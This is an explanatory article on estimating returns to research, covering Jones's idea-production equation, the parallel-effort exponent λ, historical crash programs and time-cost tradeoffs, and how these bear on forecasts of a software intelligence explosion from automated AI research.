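# Sudden surges in research effort, from the Manhattan Project to COVID-19, as tests of how progress responds to more research

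## How are returns to research estimated from gradual growth?

Research effort usually grows slowly, with a country or industry adding a few percent to its researchers and budgets each year. Economists have used decades of such growth to estimate how much technical progress a given rise in effort brings. A crash program instead raises effort many times over within a few years to reach a stated goal soon. The United States used crash programs to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s (the Manhattan Project) and to land people on the Moon in 1969 (the Apollo program), and governments and companies funded others in 2020 to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

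If artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do all the work of human AI researchers, research effort in the field could jump by a factor of hundreds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the United States took seven decades to expand its researcher population a hundredfold. Forecasts of what a sudden jump would do take their key number from periods when effort grew smoothly. Past crash programs are the closest available check on whether that number still holds in that case.

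### The law of progress

An estimate needs data over time on research input and research output. Input, or effort, is the researchers, money or equipment that go into a field each year. Output is the measured level of the technology, such as how many transistors fit on a chip or how little computation a program needs to play chess at a given strength. Output doesn't simply follow input, for two reasons. Ideas get harder to find because people make the easy improvements first, and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

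The economist Charles Jones put both drags into one equation in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the AI research institute Epoch AI, start from it, as most work on the subject does:

growth rate of A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, R is research input per year, and the constant a only sets the scale. The parallel-effort exponent λ (lambda) determines how strongly the pace responds immediately to more effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 41 percent, and a hundredfold increase raises it tenfold. The difficulty exponent β (beta) determines how fast progress gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

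Over several years, the equation implies that the rise in A^β is proportional to the sum of each year's R^λ. Reaching a given level of technology therefore requires a fixed total of R^λ, however people spread the effort over time.

Now suppose that input and output both grow at constant yearly rates, g_R and g_A. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. R^λ grows at the rate λ × g_R while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A, and for the two to cancel, λ × g_R must equal β × g_A. Hence

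r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

This ratio r is the returns to research, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth in yearly input can be used to calculate it because, in steady growth, cumulative input grows at the same rate. If the number of researchers in a field grows 6 percent a year and the technology improves 3 percent a year, r is 0.5, so doubling cumulative effort produces half a doubling of the technology, a gain of 41 percent. These two growth rates don't determine λ, however. An r of 0.5 could come from λ = 1 and β = 2 or from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, but a hundredfold jump in effort would make progress a hundred times faster if λ is 1 and about six times faster if λ is 0.4.

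### Chips and the whole economy

The best-known case is the computer chip. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report in The Register on an early version of the study. The study's working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017, also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*) put the doubling at every two years, or about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. For chips to keep that pace while each researcher achieved less, the number of researchers must have grown by roughly 6.8 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about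 5.

An r of 5 is consistent with the paper's message that ideas are getting harder to find. With λ at 1, it means a β of 0.2, so each doubling of chip density raised the research effort needed to keep up the pace by only 15 percent, but density doubled so many times that the increases added up. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson report similar figures by comparing the price of computing power with cumulative research spending. Their estimates of r are about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they say both may be somewhat too high.

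For the American economy as a whole, r is far lower. Economists usually measure output here by total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of economic growth left over after counting extra workers and capital. From 1948 to 2014 it grew 1.41 percent a year while research input grew 5.15 percent, which makes r about 0.27. Bloom and his coauthors, using a slightly different method and setting λ to 1, got about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 when they refitted the same data.

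They also found that productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. In 6 of 100 resampled versions of the data, the best-fitting λ was negative, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. They could not rule out a λ of zero in a formal test. They concluded that the data alone offer only weak evidence that the number of researchers has influenced productivity at all. Most people believe that it has, but the grounds for that belief have to come from outside these data.

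The measure of research input is shaky too. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, but college graduates in 1949 differed a good deal from those in 2015. They also wanted to include the falling price of light as a case, but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it and they saw no way to add up the research behind them.

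### Why the threshold of one matters

For chips or for a national economy, r is a matter of degree. For automated AI research, the case in which AI systems do all the work of human AI researchers, the value 1 becomes a dividing line. Hold the stock of compute (the computing capacity used to train, run and test AI systems) fixed. Software that runs twice as efficiently then lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R turns the law into

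growth rate of A = a × A^(λ − β)

with a new constant a. When λ is larger than β, that is when r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. When r is below 1, growth slows down, and at exactly 1 it stays steady.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5, and each later one is a quarter shorter than the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would end the process long before that, but the model shows what people mean by a software intelligence explosion.

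Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. If software were doubling every month when AI took over the research, an r of 0.7 would make each doubling take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still improve roughly thirtyfold in the first year. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The threshold of 1 applies to software improving itself in isolation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the help that research in one sector gives to another and the extra research that higher economic output can pay for. Growth in its model becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

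### Estimates for AI software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho produced the first estimates for software that most later work builds on. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change on a shared system and publish the gain in playing strength. They converted those gains into savings in computation and used the number of tests run per day as the measure of research effort. This gave them 255 data points between 2013 and 2024. They also applied their methods to four fields with much less data, including SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) and linear programming (a standard technique for optimizing under constraints).

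| Field | r, central estimate | Uncertainty | Output growth ÷ input growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (sample efficiency) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

*Estimates by Erdil and colleagues. Ranges are 90 percent intervals.*

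The chess row shows how the simple ratio can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and its testing 23 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the value from the full model. The formula assumes steady growth, but Stockfish improved sharply in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network to judge positions. But because testing and progress did not move in lockstep, λ could be estimated separately here. The estimate was about 0.39, which means that doubling the tests sped up progress by about 30 percent.

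In the other four fields, the output data are just one average growth rate each, such as a doubling of training efficiency every nine months in computer vision between 2012 and 2022. The input measure is the number of people who had published on the subject. The estimates start from a very wide range of possible values and are narrowed using that single growth rate. The central values of λ for these fields are between 1.26 and 2.14, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Hardly anybody believes this, but the hope is that the estimates of r are reliable even where those of λ and β individually are not. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, puts more weight on chess than on the other four fields because its data are better. Chess is also the only field with a central value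 of λ below 1.

Eth and Davidson reached a higher figure in 2025, partly by judgment. They began with estimates of 1.4 for computer vision and about 4 for algorithms in general. The second estimate compares a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with roughly 7 percent growth in programmers and computer science degrees, and they ask readers to treat it with a large grain of salt. Gains made after the main training run, through fine-tuning or better prompting, multiply with gains in training itself, which might multiply r by up to two. New abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might multiply it by up to two again. Their best guess was 1 to 4, but they then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical data come from years when compute was growing fast, and an explosion in software alone would lack that growth.

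Later work has brought the central values closer to 1. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, repeated the paper-counting method and added language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI and were highest for language models. They also estimated r without counting papers, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The continuously compounded growth rates were about 1.3 a year for compute spending, 0.85 for staff, and 1.1 for the efficiency of training language models, which means efficiency tripled each year. Compute took about two thirds of the research budget, so total research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

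Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates separate returns to research for efficiency, meaning how much research AI systems do per unit of compute, and for the share of research tasks they can do at all, which earlier work combined. The returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the share of tasks (0.60 to 8.22). An intelligence explosion requires both to exceed 1, and it occurs in 49 percent of his simulated draws. The largest source of uncertainty is the past rate of efficiency improvement, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Knowing that rate would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85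 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

### What the numbers rest on

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge gaps in their measures of research input. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from elsewhere. Residual connections, for example, are a standard part of the Transformer design behind today's language models, and were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute misses the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would lower the measured growth of input and raise the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow count of researchers in a young field can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. When it does, the narrow count gives a lower r for the same history.

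Output is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and assumed that software had improved at a constant pace, though they suspect that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up the improvement.

Compute may matter more than any of this. If two thirds of research input is compute, and compute stays fixed while AI researchers multiply, only the remaining third of the input grows. Ho and Whitfill show that, under a standard assumption about how labor and compute combine, this divides every estimate by three and puts them all below 1. More generally, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, r above 1 is the right test only if researchers can readily substitute for compute. If they cannot, the available compute limits effective research however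 many researchers there are, and software progress alone could become explosive only if a constant number of human researchers would already have made it so. Which case holds depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers and compute looked like substitutes when Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments need not grow, and like strong complements when they assumed that experiments must. Chan and colleagues regard the matter as unsettled. Tadepalli's 49 percent does not account for this question, since his model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments would use.

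Even with better data, the equation itself would be in doubt. Jones wrote it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill object that forecasters now apply it to inputs that rise by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much research people can do in parallel, so for any λ above zero, enough effort makes progress arbitrarily fast. Ho and Whitfill doubt that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could deliver unlimited software progress in five minutes. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current level of the technology caps what additional effort can achieve at any moment. This avoids the problem, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder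 to estimate from existing data.

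## What can a sudden surge show that gradual growth cannot?

Steady growth reveals r, the ratio of λ to β, but not the two exponents separately. A surge separates them because people can hire researchers and buy equipment much faster than a technology can improve. The surge factor k is effort at the height of the surge divided by effort just before it. In the first months, effort is k times higher but the technology has hardly changed, so β has almost no effect and λ can be estimated from the jump in the pace of progress, which rises by a factor of k^λ. Progress then slows as the technology improves and the remaining problems get harder, and the size of that slowdown gives β.

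### Two fields with the same returns to research

Two imaginary fields both have an r of 1.2, a value within the range of recent estimates for AI software. In both, output grows 10 percent a year and research input grows 8.3 percent a year. The low-λ field has a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25, while the high-λ field has a λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.75. Because their growth rates are the same, a researcher could not tell the two fields apart even with decades of perfect records.

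Now suppose effort in both fields jumps a hundredfold and stays there for three years. If A starts at 1, Jones's equation gives, after t years,

A^β = 1 + β × 0.10 × k^λ × t

In the low-λ field, 100^0.3 is about 4, so growth jumps from 10 to 40 percent a year. After three years, A^0.25 reaches 1.30, which makes A about 2.8. In the high-λ field, 100^0.9 is about 63, and A^0.75 reaches 15.2, which makes A about 38. These figures and those in the table are illustrations calculated from the equation, not findings from any study.

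| | Low-λ field (λ = 0.3, β = 0.25) | High-λ field (λ = 0.9, β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the surge | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| Growth just after effort jumps | 40% a year | 630% a year |
| Growth three years later | 31% a year | 42% a year |
| Total rise in output over the three years | 2.8 times | 38 times |
| Growth if effort then returns to its old level | 7.7% a year | 0.7% a year |

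*Growth rates are continuously compounded. At 630 percent a year, output doubles about every 40 days.*

Without a surge, output in either field would have grown by a factor of 1.35 over the same three years. By the end of the surge, the two fields were improving at similar rates, because each doubling of A cuts the pace of improvement by 41 percent in the high-λ field and by only 16 percent in the low-λ field. The high-λ field made nearly all its extra progress early.

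As the last row shows, the high-λ field almost stops improving if effort falls back after a surge, because the program has already used up the easier discoveries. The equation predicts a stagnant decade after a crash program when λ and β are both high, so such a decade doesn't prove that the program failed to speed anything up.

The difference between the fields eventually disappears. Suppose that after the jump, effort goes back to growing 8.3 percent a year from its new level. Each field then ends up about 250 times (100^1.2) ahead of where it would have been without the surge. The high-λ field is 109 times ahead after ten years. The low-λ field is 7.6 times ahead after ten years and still less than 100 times ahead after fifty. So r determines how far a permanent increase in effort eventually takes a field, and λ strongly affects how long that takes. A crash program lasts a few years, and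 a forecast about the first years after AI automates its own research covers a similarly short period, so estimates of r alone are little help in predicting either.

### Reading λ from a goal and two dates

Most crash programs aim at a single goal, such as a working bomb or a landing on the Moon, and leave no yearly index of technical progress behind. For these, durations are enough, because reaching a given level of technology takes a fixed total of R^λ. If a field at its old level of effort R would have needed T₀ years, and k times the effort gets there in T₁ years, then

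R^λ × T₀ = (kR)^λ × T₁

so the duration shrinks by a factor of k^λ, and

implied λ = ln(T₀ / T₁) / ln k

where ln is the natural logarithm. β drops out because both routes pass through the same levels of technology and meet the same difficulties on the way. Suppose a goal was 20 years away and 50 times the effort reached it in 4 years. Then the implied λ is ln 5 / ln 50, or about 0.41. This, like the rest of the arithmetic under this heading, is an invented example and describes no actual program.

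The weak point is T₀, the time the goal would have taken without the surge, because nobody observed it. If T₀ was 10 years, the implied λ in the example falls to 0.23, and if it was 40 years, λ rises to 0.59. Getting T₀ wrong by a factor of two shifts λ by ln 2 / ln k, which is 0.18 for a fiftyfold surge, 0.10 for a thousandfold one, and 1.0 for a doubling of effort. The formula is therefore most useful for the largest surges and close to useless for a doubled budget, where only data on yearly output can help.

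The implied λ also depends on the size of the surge. It is 0.50 if effort in the example rose 25 times, and 0.35 if it rose 100 times. The formula also assumes that effort jumps to its peak on the first day and stays there, but real programs take time to hire and build. If effort over the four years ran at 10, 50, 50 and 30 times the old level, the λ that explains the saving is about 0.46, not 0.41. Allowing for growth that would have happened anyway also raises λ. If effort would have risen 5 percent a year without the surge, λ would be about 0.47. Estimates that use peak effort and assume effort would otherwise have stayed constant therefore tend to be too low.

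Other errors make the estimate too high. The formula counts all the time saved as an effect of the surge, including any that came from luck or from officials waiving their usual procedures. A breakthrough shortly before the program began may already have brought the goal close, which makes T₀ shorter than the earlier record suggests. A hurried program may also accept a crude and expensive design where a slower one would have waited for a better one, in which case part of the time saved comes from using a worse design.

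### What forecasters assume about λ

Forecasts of automated AI research need a value for λ, which forecasters mostly choose by judgment. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They set λ at 0.6 and say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about its value.

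The 0.6 doesn't apply directly to the extra researchers, because the model counts research input as an equally weighted mix of labor and computing power for experiments, and computing power stays fixed in the simulation. The exponent on labor alone is therefore half of 0.6, or 0.3, and the simulation draws it from a range of 0.15 to 0.6. Thirty times as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so they multiply the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Researchers who think thirty times as fast add no further duplication, so they multiply it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two give a speed-up of about 15. A λ of 0.2 instead of 0.6 would have given about 8, and a λ of 1 would have given 30.

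Because the evidence on λ is so weak, Davidson and Houlden also estimated the speed-up in other ways. Five AI researchers they surveyed expected overall AI progress to run between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, that means software progress would be 10 times as fast. When the same researchers were asked about each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI development, reached a speed-up of 21 times, starting from researchers' estimate that they would work 40 percent slower with a tenth of their compute. All of these are people's guesses about a situation that none of them has seen.

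The simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The median is lower than most of the individual estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements before full automation. Thirty times as many researchers working thirty times as fast supply 900 times the labor. By the formula for implied λ, a speed-up of 8 from that much labor gives a λ of 0.31, and the ends of the range give 0.10 and 0.51. These values can be compared with those from historical episodes, but crash programs usually buy equipment as well as hiring people, so the right comparison for them is closer to the 0.6 for all inputs than to the 0.3 for labor alone.

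Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that past growth can settle little. They draw r and λ, the exponent on labor, independently because they have data only for r. Since r is λ divided by β, a draw with a high λ must also have a high β to match the observed r. They report a roughly 60 percent chance that the software intelligence explosion packs more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 percent chance that it packs in more than ten. λ also affects how the pace changes later. With r at 1.2, each doubling of software takes 3.4 percent less time than the one before if λ is 0.3, and 6.7 percent less if it is 0.6, before any slowdown from approaching the limits of what software can do.

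Some forecasters prefer a λ of around 0.4, and others think this is too low. They disagree partly about the range of team sizes over which the equation holds. At 0.4, 1,000 researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher of average skill working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a large AI company. But they would also achieve as much as 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. A single exponent may not hold across the whole range, so 0.4 could be right for a company that grows tenfold but wrong for one that grows a thousandfold. Some forecasters also include the drag from limited compute in λ and others do not, which adds to the disagreement.

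Economists have produced many more estimates, though for a different purpose. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pools studies of how the creation of new knowledge responds to research resources. The title refers to the stepping-on-toes effect, the usual name for the losses that λ measures. The average estimate was only about 0.2. Estimates were higher in studies that counted research labor, and lower in studies that used population as the measure or included only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print certain results more readily than others.

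The average of 0.2 is far lower than the value in the AI simulations. But the studies behind it come from the literature on economic growth, where sudden jumps are rare, so λ is hard to separate from β. The chess estimate of 0.39 has the same weakness, since chess testing grew over about a decade rather than in one jump.

| λ | Basis | Pace of progress with 100 times the effort | Time to reach a goal 20 years away |
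|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | average in the growth literature | 2.5 times | 8 years |
| 0.3 | AI simulation, extra labor with fixed compute | 4 times | 5 years |
| 0.39 | computer chess | 6 times | 3.3 years |
| 0.6 | AI simulation, all inputs rising together | 16 times | 1.3 years |
| 1 | no losses from working in parallel | 100 times | 10 weeks |

*The last two columns are calculated from Jones's equation.*

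### A ceiling on useful effort

Jones's equation sets no limit that would rule out doing 20 years of research in ten weeks, though that is hard to believe. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. Doubling the workers, machines and land that make a product can at least double output, because the same process can be run twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of a discovery is enough for everybody. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful pieces, do the pieces at the same time and combine the results.

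His example is a robot factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might let them rebuild the factory much faster. So the limit depends on the available tools and isn't a law of physics.

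Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. In his model, effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the capacity to use it in parallel. He describes two such limits in AI research. First, many experiments consist of steps that each need the result of the one before, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any single one. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other, share results and agree on directions. They cannot get around these limits by running every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, storing all the possible models with present technology would need a structure so large that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe.

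What happens after automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research input, Jones's equation gives the right answer and r decides whether progress explodes.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

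In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion from software alone, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell expects machine researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records directly. That could raise the ceiling once by a large amount, but a population of AI researchers that kept growing fast enough could reach the new ceiling too.

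Tadepalli's model also has a ceiling, but it comes from the tasks that AI cannot do. Let L be the amount of human research labor and α the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity cannot exceed L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ, which is below 1, measures how easily progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another. If σ is 0.5, for example, capacity can reach at most 4 times L when AI does half the tasks and 100 times L when it does 90 percent. This ceiling disappears when AI can do every task, but Trammell's remains because it limits how much work of any kind, by humans or machines, can usefully go on at once.

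Trammell believes that parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, so the main limit on progress was a shortage of researchers and money. If he is right, ordinary growth took place below the ceiling, and we can't learn from it how high the ceiling was. A field can have the same r, the same λ and the same smooth history whether its ceiling is at two or a thousand times its current effort. Crash programs are among the few cases in which research effort might have reached the ceiling.

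Suppose, in a simple version of Trammell's model, that λ is 0.6 and present tools can absorb at most ten times present effort. A tenfold surge then makes progress four times as fast, and so does a hundredfold or thousandfold surge, because effort above that limit is wasted. Putting these cases into the formula gives an implied λ of 0.6 for the tenfold surge, 0.3 for the hundredfold one and 0.2 for the thousandfold one. Under Jones's equation, it would be 0.6 for all three. Finding a lower implied λ for larger surges would therefore support Trammell's model, but only weakly, because the largest surges also took place in different fields.

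The timing of progress would differ too. In Jones's equation, the pace is fastest on the day effort jumps and then declines. With a ceiling, a program that first spent money on better instruments, test facilities or ways to divide the work would speed up as those came into use. Historical records might show this if they are detailed enough to follow a program year by year. Trammell says hardly anybody has studied how fast the ceiling rises, and proposes measuring it by having growing teams of AI agents work on a fixed problem.

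### The record for each episode

Comparing a historical episode with these predictions takes six entries.

| Entry | What goes in it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Input before and at the peak | Researchers, money or equipment per year, always stating which. The ratio is the surge factor k. | Spending on factories and production can pass for research. The count before the surge may leave out related work elsewhere. |
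| Duration | The years from the rise in effort to the goal, or to the end of the funding | Preparatory work before the official start |
| Output measure | The goal itself, or a measured level such as payload to orbit | A goal that became easier or harder on the way |
| Time without the surge | A range, based on the earlier trend, on rival programs or on forecasts by people at the time | Hindsight, and discoveries that had already brought the goal close |
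| Implied λ | ln(time without the surge / time with it) / ln k, worked out for both ends of the range | Effort that climbed slowly to its peak, which makes the figure too low |
| Confidence | High, medium or low, depending on the weakest of the other entries | A precise figure for money beside a vague one for time |

When a program had no single goal, as with a larger budget for a whole field of medicine, there is no clear way to define how long the work would have taken without the surge. The test is then whether multiplying effort by k multiplied yearly output by about k^λ, and how long that took.

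## What does it cost to finish a research project sooner?

Every estimate of implied λ depends on how long a goal would have taken without the surge, which nobody observed. Companies and government agencies face a smaller version of the same problem when they decide how much extra to pay for an earlier finish. Economists have studied that choice since the early 1960s, and the extra cost of finishing sooner gives a separate way to estimate λ.

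Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, traces the idea to his work with M. J. Peck on how the American military developed advanced weapons. In a book published in 1962, they argued that whoever schedules a research and development (R&D) project trades speed against cost. Managers can save time in three ways:

- They can assign more people to the project, though each addition helps less than the one before.
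- They can overlap steps, starting one before the tests in an earlier step have given all the information it could use.
- They can follow parallel paths, which means working on several rival solutions at the same time so that at least one succeeds early.

Industry already tried several approaches at once. DuPont's chemists made 81 polyamides in 1934 in the search that led to nylon, and tested five of them further. The United States government at first backed five ways of making the material for an atomic bomb.

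### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson published a worked example of parallel paths, which Scherer retells. An air force wants a new fighter but doesn't know which designs will turn out well. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and making it work takes another 50 months and $100 million. If several prototypes turn out well, the air force picks one of them at random. If none does, it finishes a poor one.

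With a single prototype, the project takes 58 months and costs $90 million on average. Building two prototypes in parallel cuts these averages to 50.8 months and $88 million. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it lowers the chance of having only poor designs from 60 to 36 percent, which saves $12 million on average. Each prototype after the second saves time but raises the total cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, building three in parallel is best.

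Nelson compared only plans that build all their prototypes at once. Scherer added plans that build them in series, in which the air force tests each prototype before starting the next and stops as soon as it finds a good design. If it reaches the last planned prototype, it finishes that one whatever the tests show.

| Plan | Average duration | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four prototypes in series | 67.4 months | $78.2 million |
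| Up to three in series | 65.7 months | $80.4 million |
| Up to two in series | 62.8 months | $84.0 million |
| One prototype | 58.0 months | $90.0 million |
| Two in parallel | 50.8 months | $88.0 million |
| Three in parallel | 46.5 months | $90.8 million |
| Four in parallel | 43.9 months | $96.5 million |
| Five in parallel | 42.3 months | $103.9 million |

*Calculated from Nelson's assumptions.*

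Faster plans cost more, except that a single prototype is both slower and more expensive than two in parallel. Building two prototypes in parallel instead of three in series saves about 15 months and costs an extra $7.6 million, or roughly $510,000 for each month saved. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the air force would do with the aircraft in those months. Scherer objected to Nelson's fixed charge for delay on these grounds. A late project loses the benefits it would have brought during the delay, so the more valuable the result, the more a sponsor should spend on parallel paths.

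### When to work in series

The fighter example rests on one set of invented numbers. Scherer (1966) gives a more general model in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. He imagined a problem with many possible approaches, each of which has the same small chance of solving it, costs the same and takes one period to try. With ten approaches that each have a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. Trying all ten at once takes one period and costs ten units. Trying them one at a time takes about 4.5 periods and costs about 4.5 units on average, because researchers can stop at the first success.

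Scherer proved that in this model the expected cost falls as a project spreads its approaches over more periods, and that it falls by less with each period added. Each further cut in time therefore costs more than the last. Trying every approach in one period cost 1.4 times as much as spreading them evenly over 25 periods when the goal was a 50 percent chance of success, and 4.3 times as much when the goal was 99 percent. The ratio is higher for 99 percent because a sponsor who wants near certainty needs a long list of approaches, and researchers who try them in series usually succeed long before the end of the list.

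Trying approaches one after another becomes more attractive if researchers learn from failures, because each attempt can then draw on the ones before it. Parallel work becomes more attractive if teams exchange ideas, or if solutions differ in quality so that a second success is worth having. Scherer accepted that an exchange of ideas might make a very slow schedule more expensive than a moderately quick one, but he doubted that it could make faster schedules cheaper across the whole range. One reason was that teams in a single organization tend to follow the narrow line its leading scientists favor, so ten parallel teams may be trying far fewer than ten different approaches.

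If cost were all that mattered, a sponsor would leave most of the approaches until late, since an early success could make them unnecessary. Scherer calculated the cheapest schedule for trying 60 approaches over six periods, each approach with a 5 percent chance of success. The schedule had 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 approaches in successive periods. It cost only 3.3 percent less than running ten in each period, so getting the exact schedule right hardly matters. His 2011 calculations suggest that splitting the trials into two rounds is much more profitable than running them all at once, though in one case it raised the expected duration from 1 year to 1.42 years. Third and fourth rounds added little profit.

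### From the price of speed to λ

The time–cost elasticity ε (epsilon) is the percentage rise in a project's total cost for each one percent cut in its duration. Jones's equation ties it directly to λ. If D is the fixed total of R^λ that a goal requires, a project that runs at a constant effort R for T years needs

R^λ × T = D, so R = (D / T)^(1/λ)

If a unit of effort always costs the same, the total cost is proportional to R × T, which gives

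cost ∝ T^(−(1−λ)/λ)

The exponent means that a one percent cut in duration raises the cost by about (1 − λ)/λ percent. Hence

ε = (1 − λ) / λ and λ = 1 / (1 + ε)

If λ is 1, finishing a project sooner costs nothing extra, because twice as many people finish in half the time for the same total pay. The lower λ is, the more it costs to finish sooner.

| λ | ε | Cost of finishing in half the time | Cost of finishing in a tenth of the time |
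|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 5 times | 215 times |
| 0.39 | 1.6 | 3 times | 37 times |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.74 | 0.35 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 0 | no extra cost | no extra cost |

*Calculated from the formula above, which assumes constant effort.*

The row for 0.74 comes from Nelson's fighter. Moving from three prototypes in series to two in parallel raises spending per month by 42 percent and makes the project 29 percent faster, which gives an ε of about 0.35 and a λ of about 0.74. Nelson invented the numbers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that λ can fall as a project gets faster. Going from two parallel prototypes to three again gives a λ of 0.74, but going from three to four gives 0.49, and from four to five 0.33. No number of prototypes can bring the project below 40 months, because the air force always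 has to test a design before finishing it. Close to that limit, λ is practically zero. The order of the steps therefore puts a ceiling on useful effort, much like the one in Trammell's model.

Scherer's 1966 model can be converted in the same way. Packing 25 periods of work into one raises effort per period 25 times. This makes the expected duration 18 times shorter if the goal is a 50 percent chance of success, so λ is 0.90, but only about 6 times shorter if the goal is 99 percent, so λ is 0.55. The model leaves out learning and the difficulty of coordinating a large team, so these losses come only from running approaches that turn out to be unnecessary. A sponsor who cannot accept failure should expect a lower λ than one who can, even with the same researchers and the same problem.

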